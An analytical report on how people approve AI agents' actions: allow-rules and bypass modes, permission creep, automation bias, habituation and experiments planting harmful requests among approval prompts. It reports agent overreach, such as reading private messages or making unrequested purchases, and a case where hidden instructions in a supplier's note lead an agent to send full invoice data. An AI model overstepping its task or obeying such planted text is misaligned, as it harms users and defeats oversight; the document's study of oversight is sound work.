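An allow-rule is a stored instruction that lets all matching actions run without a prompt. Claude Code keeps such rules in a settings file. A developer tired of approving the same test command can write a rule for that command alone, which is a small and sensible grant. A rule for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, grants much more authority. If the rule allows any command that starts with "python", the agent can write a Python script that deletes a folder or uploads a password file, then run it without asking.

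Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and "another 43%" have interpreter rules that amount to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with allow-rules. In the first case, almost everyone with an allow-rule has one that permits practically anything. In the second, about 24% of active users do. Even 24% is a large share, given that probably no manager approved the permission.

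Users can also remove prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or by starting a session in bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The 62% includes people who did so only once, and some of the bypassed sessions may have run inside a disposable copy of a project, where an agent can do little harm.

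Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment. The percentages don't describe companies alone, because Anthropic's users include individuals on personal plans. Companies whose administrators set a default mode for the whole organization may have quite different figures. Gusto, a customer that Anthropic cites, adopted the automated reviewer because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were being pushed to bypass the checks entirely.

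Removing a broad rule is harder than adding one. While the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the settings file. They apply again when the user switches to another mode. An audit of only the agent's current behavior would miss these rules.

Software can also widen an agent's authority by inferring the user's preferences. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a research prototype that adjusts how often it asks each user for approval. In one test, a simulated user approved 95% of an initial set of requests. The system inferred that the user preferred fewer interruptions and stopped asking for approval before starting low-risk plans. It still asked about plans involving security-sensitive files, which limits the danger. But both the careful and the careless clerk approved 97% of the invoice agent's requests, so a payment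 system built this way would ask both of them less often.

A product may also skip an approval step that the user has turned on. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that Claude sometimes let an automated reviewer decide, without telling the user, even when the user had selected "Needs approval". In the documented case, Claude created an email draft. A draft does little harm, but a company with a policy that "a person approves every email action" would have broken it without knowing.

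Sometimes an agent's permissions stay the same and only the supervision disappears. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that on six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, deployed agents often start in response to an event, such as a new email, and finish with nobody involved. Suppose an employee builds the invoice agent on such a platform and watches every trial run. Once the employee turns on the email trigger, which takes one click, an outsider can start the agent by sending it an invoice.

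An agent that runs under an employee's login also receives any access the employee gains later. If a clerk takes over supplier records while a colleague is on leave, the clerk's invoice agent can immediately edit bank details too. Whoever approved the change was thinking about the clerk, not the agent. Shared logins seem to be common even where companies have rules for agents. In another VentureBeat survey, which Plumb links to, 22 of 37 companies that enforce agent permissions still had agents sharing credentials.

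A company may also give a pilot project broad permissions because nobody knows yet what the agent will need, and plan to narrow them later. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz, "that day rarely comes", because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. This is a vendor's opinion, but it is consistent with Illumio's survey, in which 62% of respondents deployed before their safeguards were ready.

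All these routes give AI agents access that companies may not know about. In Illumio's survey, 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24% said AI had reached data it should not have. Among the companies in the Vanson Bourne survey that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning that non-human identities, the accounts that belong to software, are outgrowing the systems companies use to track them.

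### Why managers confirm access they do not understand

The usual remedy for permission creep is an access review, in which a manager periodically confirms or revokes the access that people and programs hold. Companies ran these reviews for staff long before AI agents existed, and reviewers already found them difficult.

*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) draws on interviews with people involved in these reviews. The difficulties included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews, human error and exceptional cases. To judge a permission properly, a reviewer has to know the employee's job, what the permission allows and how the employee came to have it, none of which is explained by a line such as "J. Smith, FIN_AP_EXEC_3, confirm or revoke".

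The number of permissions alone can make a real review impossible. If a manager has an hour to review 15 employees and 10 agents, each with 30 permissions, that leaves less than five seconds for each of the 750 decisions.

The manager also has an incentive to confirm access. If the manager wrongly revokes the invoice agent's access to the bank, Friday's payments stop and suppliers complain, but wrongly confirming it usually causes no problem, and any problem it does cause may appear months after the review.

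Jaferian and colleagues then designed an interface called AuthzMap to supply the information reviewers lacked, and compared it with two existing systems in a study with several hundred participants. AuthzMap made the review more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. A company that measured its reviews by how quickly managers finished them would count that as a clear success, even though the managers were hardly any better at spotting wrong permissions.

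Agents' permissions are probably even harder to review than employees'. When an employee changes jobs, the personnel department records the change, which gives the reviewer a reason to look at old permissions. An agent's job can change when someone rewrites its instructions from "report mismatches" to "settle invoices", and there may be no record of that outside the team. A review of central accounts might also miss an allow-rule stored on a developer's laptop.

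A log of which permissions the agent has used would help the manager decide which to remove. If the invoice agent has been able to edit supplier records for six months and has never done so, the manager can remove that permission with little risk. If the agent has used a permission, that is weaker evidence that it needs it, since agents often use more powerful tools than a task requires. But about half the companies in Illumio's survey could not audit every action.

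### When fewer approvals are a deliberate choice

People may stop approving each step because they have found a better way to supervise, so wider access doesn't always mean that supervision has lapsed. Anthropic argues this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and the company's other agent services.

New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study. Users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something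 goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions counts in favour of Anthropic's reading, because interruptions would probably fall if experienced users had merely stopped paying attention. But the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident or more skilled from the start. The rise is also weak evidence of how well users catch harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

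Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less makes sense if the agent needs less help, but a higher success rate doesn't show that the agent stayed within its task. It could finish the job and still have read files it should not have opened.

Outside researchers found that users often supervised agents in real sessions, but mostly after the agent had acted. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. They pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. Even users who left all the code-writing to the agent pushed back often.

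Many developers want to keep some control without approving everything. In 59% of the responses about giving agents more autonomy in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". This would be a wider grant with firmer technical limits, and a company could reasonably approve it as a promotion. A rule that allows every Python script also removes the approval prompts, but it doesn't set those limits.

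Anthropic recommends against requiring approval for every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may well be right for code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version. The Decoder reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API, while finance accounts for no more than a few percent. The evidence for letting agents work and interrupting them when needed therefore comes largely from work in which a late correction still helps. For interruption to work as well with the invoice agent, the company would have to hold each payment for a day or so before sending it.

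## Why people who approve routine requests stop checking them

A clerk who approves a fraudulent payment after months of good ones may not be tired, although people tend to blame such mistakes on "approval fatigue". Two other possible causes are automation bias and habituation, both introduced in the first section. The clerk may also have stopped expecting fraud because it is so rare, or may have 60 payments to send before the bank closes. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes separately, in settings such as cockpits, hospitals and web browsers. The causes also need different remedies, since rest won't help a clerk who trusts the agent too much.

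### Trusting a system that is usually right

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how people supervise automated systems. They describe complacency as a lapse in monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and automation bias as giving the system's advice too much weight when making a decision. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. A clerk who answers the phone while payments queue up may check them less carefully. Even a clerk who looks directly at a payment may accept it because the agent proposed it.

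Automation bias can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. Some participants monitored the instruments unaided, while others had a computer that also tracked the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, but only the instruments were completely reliable. Participants with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when the instruments contradicted it.

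*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured commission errors among 28 people trained in pathology. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then assessed the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

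In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), a participant who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI's advice changed a wrong answer to a right one. Although the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected, it brought people's estimates closer to the truth on average.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share of bad advice that people accepted must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some of the 38 may have changed their answer even without its advice. The participants also resisted the AI more than the word "bias" suggests, since they rarely crossed the 25% line on its advice.

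The same experiment tested time pressure by giving participants a ten-second countdown on half the images. They made 19 of these commission errors with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Across all the images, people moved somewhat further towards the AI's estimate when they were rushed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the data and found that more experienced participants relied on the AI less. They also note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

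Time pressure is therefore the least certain of the four causes. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown on each image is unlike most real work, where one deadline usually covers many cases. A clerk with an hour to review 60 payments can choose which ones to skim.

### Seeing the same warning too often

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest study of how people respond to repeated warnings, found that users heeded most types of browser security warning. It recorded responses to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, depending on the browser and the type of threat, and 33% of Firefox's warnings that it could not confirm a site's identity. The exception was Chrome's version of the identity warning, which users clicked through 70.2% of the time.

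The warnings about malicious sites were almost always right. Identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site had set up its security certificate incorrectly. Chrome users treated the three main certificate problems differently:

| Certificate problem | Share of Chrome's identity warnings | Users clicked through | About half clicked through within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
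| Name does not match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Users dismissed warnings about the most common certificate problem most often and fastest, which Akhawe and Felt take as a sign of warning fatigue. They did not measure attention, though, and they offer another explanation. An expired certificate may surprise someone who has used the site before, but a site with an untrusted issuer triggered the same warning on every visit because Chrome did not remember earlier choices at the time. Regular users of such a site may have correctly learned that the warning meant nothing there.

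Brain-imaging studies measure attention more directly. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, Schneier quotes one in which activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* followed people through a five-day working week with brain scans and eye tracking. Their attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less as the weeks went on.

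This is probably the closest parallel to an agent's approval prompts, because both repeatedly show people the same question and the same button. The overnight recovery also helps separate habituation from trust. A clerk who has stopped checking out of habituation should read Monday's first payment more carefully than Friday's last, while one who trusts the agent has no reason to read either.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

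People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are searching for them. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually end each search sooner.

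In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools, such as hammers, among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
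|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest tools before they used the correction key. Many of their errors were therefore hasty key presses. A clerk may likewise notice a strange account number just after clicking "approve", but can stop the payment only if it has not gone out yet.

Haste does not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result would matter much in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and have time to correct themselves. But later studies found that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which describes the effect as stubborn. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis,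 Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

Detection can fall much further when the target is even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

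This is a problem for staged permissions, because a better agent gives its reviewer fewer errors to find. Suppose the invoice agent improves, so that harmful payments fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 70% to 30% as a result. Out of 10,000 payments, seven harmful ones now get through instead of 30. The company is still much better off, but only three would have got through if the clerk had stayed as alert as before. The catch rates are invented but close to those in the baggage experiments.

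### When skipping the check makes sense

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, whereas the accounts above all treat the missed check as a failure of attention or judgment. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find the one true exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time.

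Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion had to solve the maze themselves to check it, and they accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes got harder. Others also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the largest mazes, where following a line is far quicker than finding a route, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The line made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

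For a clerk deciding whether to check a payment, the same reasoning gives a simple inequality. Check if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the payment is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes through, *d* is the chance that a check would catch it, and *k* is the cost of checking. The first section put the invoice agent's harmful payments at 1%, the loss from each at $2,000 and the cost of a review at $2. If a check catches 90% of harmful payments, the inequality gives these results:

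| Case | *p* | *L* | *d* | Expected saving | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 1% | $2,000 | 90% | $18.00 | Yes |
| The screen hides the altered account number | 1% | $2,000 | 0% | $0 | No |
| Agent with a long clean record | 0.05% | $2,000 | 90% | $0.90 | No |
| Same agent, large invoice | 0.05% | $50,000 | 90% | $22.50 | Yes |
| Clerk feels only $100 of the loss | 1% | $100 | 90% | $0.90 | No |

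In the second case, telling the clerk to be more careful doesn't help, because nothing on the screen would reveal the problem. The clerk could phone the supplier, but that makes checking more work. In the last case, the company loses $2,000 while the clerk loses only some standing with the manager, so the clerk may skip a check that the company would want, without misjudging anything.

A good record reduces checking by lowering *p*, the chance that the next payment is harmful. Suppose the clerk starts by treating every possible rate of harmful payments as equally likely. After *n* payments that all turn out fine, by Laplace's rule of succession, *p* is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 1% after 98 good payments. Checking stops being worthwhile when *p* falls to $2 ÷ ($2,000 × 0.9), or one in 900, which happens after 898 good payments. At 60 payments a week, a rational clerk would stop checking after about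 15 weeks.

That conclusion depends on the record being accurate, but the record counts any fraud the clerk misses as a good payment. Once the clerk stops checking, there are fewer chances to correct the count. The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is no longer true if a fraudster sends an altered invoice in week 16 or a software update changes how the agent reads invoices. The maze experiments cannot show how well people allow for such changes, because Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during the main task to keep participants' opinion of the AI steady.

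If the risk really has fallen to one in 2,000, the company should probably drop the check for small payments. Reviewing 10,000 of them would cost $20,000 and prevent about $9,000 of losses. It would be worse to keep requiring the clerk's approval after the clerk has sensibly stopped checking, because the company would still be relying on those approvals.

However, some misses are involuntary. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports experiments in which rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* similarly says that people have little voluntary control over this effect and can't overcome it by reminding themselves that the search is important. A bonus for each fraud caught might persuade the clerk to open every payment, but the clerk might still miss some of the altered account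 numbers.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these experiments asked people to approve an agent's actions. The older research helps explain why people approve dangerous commands, but tests that plant such commands among real agent prompts are better evidence of how often they do.

The findings on habituation probably carry over best to agent prompts, although people may ignore these prompts more often than browser warnings. A browser shows a warning when it detects a possible problem. An agent's prompt often appears because the action belongs to a certain class, such as payments, and nearly all of those are fine. In that respect it is more like the identity warnings that Chrome users ignored than the malicious-site warnings they mostly heeded. Akhawe and Felt also found that users opened the "Help me understand" text on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. If a payment prompt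 puts the account number behind a "details" link, few clerks are likely to see it.

The findings on automation bias apply when a person judges one proposal at a time. But the pathologists had already made their own estimates, though two weeks earlier, and they mostly stayed on the same side of the cutoff when the AI disagreed. The clerk usually lacks this advantage, because they start from the agent's proposal and have no earlier answer to defend.

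The comparison with searching for rare targets is the loosest. A hammer is visible in a single picture, and everyone knows what one looks like. The harm an agent does may be spread over several steps that each look reasonable, such as a change to a supplier's bank details followed by an ordinary payment. If a different person approves each step, none of them sees the whole fraud, however alert they are, and a longer look or a key for correcting mistakes would not help.

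A low catch rate therefore does not prove reviewers were inattentive. Jarmak points out that a reviewer may look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence, and that in a large codebase neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. One way to tell whether inattention was the cause is to show reviewers a case they missed, with all the relevant records and no time limit. If they still can't see the problem, more vigilance won't help, and they need better information or different expertise.

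### Rules that depend on an attentive reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system.

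That last requirement looks weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A clerk can know about the bias and still approve the payment. The requirements to let people override and stop the system look stronger, because they give a reviewer who does notice a problem the power to act.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company planning around these dates would need to check the Act's current text. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not require the invoice company to have its clerk.

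Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI directly covers such an agent, but it is voluntary. It recommends that companies set technical limits, choose when a person must approve an action, such as before anything irreversible, and audit whether their human oversight works. An audit goes further than asking reviewers to be aware of automation bias, because it could show that they catch almost nothing. The framework lets each company decide what result would be good enough.

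The Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing agents, along with least privilege and the ability to interrupt an agent. It adds that the evidence is considerably more mature for some principles than for others.

Ben Green, whose study of government oversight policies came up in the first section, argues that rules requiring oversight can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to systems that nobody can supervise. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the official who signs off on each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would instead require it to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and submit both to public review.

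For the invoice company, this would mean giving the agent the payment tool only after testing whether clerks can spot an altered account number on the actual approval screen. If they can't, the company could not count a clerk's signature as the safeguard and would have to fix the screen, rely on a technical limit or keep the agent at the drafting stage.

There is still a good case for keeping the duty. Without it, a supplier could sell a system that nobody can override, and a company could run it with nobody in charge. Someone refused a loan by mistake can also appeal to a person with the authority to reverse the decision, even if nobody noticed the error at the time. The research does not show that reviewers are useless, since most browser users heeded most kinds of warning, and people in the maze experiments checked more when checking was easy.

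Green's objection is strongest against rules that treat the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety. Requiring companies to also measure what their reviewers catch would answer much of it, though regulators would have to decide how low the catch rate can fall before the approval step no longer counts. For the invoice agent, the minimum acceptable rate depends on the size of the payments and how long the company has to recover the money.

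## How often people stop a harmful agent action

In 2026, researchers planted bad requests among AI agents' approval prompts and measured how often people refused them. Users of a coding agent refused 13.6% of the bad requests, while people supervising a personal assistant refused 59.6%. A company could use these figures to argue for or against human approval, so it helps to know what each experiment asked people to do.

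### One dangerous command per session

The lower figure comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

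Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the planted prompt. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to have passed 50 before the dangerous command appeared, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than habituation.

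The testers' 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session may overstate how well they recognized danger. Claude Code's real users approve 97% of prompts, so they refuse about 3%. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than a routine one. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't check this.

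With only one planted case per person, the experiment also cannot show whether about one tester in seven is careful and would catch nearly every dangerous command, or whether every tester catches about one in seven. A company could use repeated tests to find careful reviewers and give them the risky approvals, but only if the first explanation is right.

Having nothing to lose in the test environment probably made testers less careful about approving a command that deletes everything. A developer with a week of unsaved work on the same machine might read more closely. But being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger. Anthropic has not published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It is also unclear how well the testers could understand the commands, since they are described as "professional testers"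 in the article but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart.

Anthropic has an interest in promoting its automated reviewer. That doesn't change the count of 143, but the company chose the commands and which results to report. The most important missing result is the false refusal rate, because a reviewer could catch every harmful command by refusing all commands.

The experiment is strong evidence that people busy with another task will often approve dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence that a developer or an accounts clerk would catch about 14% of them at work.

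### Seven actions nobody asked for

The higher figure comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan preregistered the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some evening planning, with no real money or data at risk.

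The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let eight of the necessary actions run and asked about the other ten actions, which included all seven overreach actions. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

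| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model filters the prompts | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user writes the rules | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

The model filtered out eight harmless prompts and missed no overreach, which raised the share of overreach among the prompts people saw from 39% to 70%. People still caught slightly less of it. The groups are too small to show that filtering made people worse at catching overreach, but it didn't visibly help them either.

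Most of the people who wrote rules set no limits. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". This helps explain the result for the rules, which is more surprising because people who set limits in advance should be harder to talk into exceptions.

The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach attempts. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. So people explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

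The 66.8% probably overstates how lenient these people were. People who wrote "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so more of the answers came from people who had not ruled the action out. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan could not establish why people approved so much, but some changed their minds. In 56 cases, participants got a prompt about a kind of action they had said, before the simulated day, that the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those actions.

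Choosing "ask" was still understandable. For private information, 23 of the 35 people chose it, although a "never" rule would have blocked two kinds of overreach without stopping any necessary action. They couldn't have known that in advance, and in other categories "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions across the group. An accounts clerk who sets "ask me about new suppliers" has the same reason to keep the choice open. But that rule only postpones the decision until the payment is waiting and the clerk is busy.

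The groups were small, and Yan did not assign everyone at random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, to make its size closer to the others. These late recruits make up 19 of its 35 members and could differ from the people who arrived earlier. With them included, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Without them, the gap was 25.0 points, so the late recruits didn't create it. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points in the full sample. The gap between the rules and the model's filter was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

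Overreach also isn't always harmful. People who had to approve each action refused the public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but refused a call to the airport to confirm the flight only 12% of the time. They refused each of the other five actions 65% to 68% of the time. Many participants may have noticed that they hadn't asked for the call but welcomed it anyway. If the call is excluded, the group's catch rate rises to about 68%.

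A user can approve extra help from a personal assistant, but an employee may lack the authority to approve it for the company. If the invoice agent offers to pay a supplier early in return for a discount, the clerk may think it's a good idea and approve it. The payment would still be overreach if only the finance manager is allowed to change payment terms.

### How both rates can be true

Two other tests help explain the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious, using one of four approval screens. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. An individual developer built the game and collected more than 400,000 decisions.

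| Test | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, every action approved | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About two-thirds | No overall figure |

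Nobody has varied the differences between these tests one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes to the gap in results. But some can be ruled out as the main cause. Long sessions, for example, explain little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

How often people stop bad requests probably depends a good deal on how common those requests are. In the other three tests, at least a third of the requests were bad, so people soon learned to expect them. A tester who met Anthropic's planted command after 50 ordinary prompts had seen nothing dangerous to put them on guard. People miss rare targets more often, as the previous section described. *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people overseeing coding agents, suggests that a recent failure can make them more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden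 defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

People also check an agent's actions more carefully when checking is their main task. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and the game warned players about threats. Anthropic's testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. Most office workers who approve an agent's actions are probably also interrupted while doing other work.

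Plain wording may have helped Yan's participants, who spent only about eight seconds on each decision. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" makes the consequence clear. A typed command can do the same damage but mean nothing to someone who doesn't know it. Even people who know the command can be misled by a familiar name. The command players missed most often in the game was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. The name suggests a harmless report, but the script behind it sent data to an outside server. The game showed the script in the agent's log just above the prompt.

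Reviewers can't recognize some harmful requests from a description of the action alone, however it is worded. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the ordinary prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. The catch rate rose from 45.0% with that prompt to 75.8% with a screen that also showed the user's original restriction, where the file's contents came from and what sending it would do. Refusals of acceptable requests also rose, from 8.3% to 14.2%. Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

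How often people stop a harmful action can depend heavily on the kind of harm. Players of the game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that went outside the agent's task to read things like cloud passwords. The share of prompts that Yan's participants refused ranged from 12% to 79%, depending on the action. That range is wider than the gap between Yan's average and Anthropic's, even though the people and the screen stayed the same. A single catch rate therefore depends as much on which harmful requests the researcher chose as on the reviewers.

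The difference in population is harder to interpret. Anthropic's testers work in software, so they should have been better than Yan's participants at reading the commands in technical requests. But they may have answered thousands of similar prompts before the study began, and none of the experiments measured this prior exposure.

Some people in the game also reached a high catch rate by refusing too many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Refusing often is sensible in a game where a third of the commands are threats. At work, someone who refused nearly half of the harmless requests would soon face complaints or turn the prompts off.

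The clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments has other work to do and meets a harmful payment about once in a hundred. Those conditions are closer to Anthropic's experiment, while the plain wording of a payment request is closer to Yan's. Here is what each catch rate would be worth over 1,000 payments, ten of them harmful, at the prices used earlier ($2,000 lost per harmful payment and $2 per review):

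| Catch rate | Harmful payments stopped | Loss prevented | After $2,000 of review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% (Yan, every action approved) | 6.0 | $11,920 | $9,920 gained |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 1.4 | $2,720 | $720 gained |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,000 lost |

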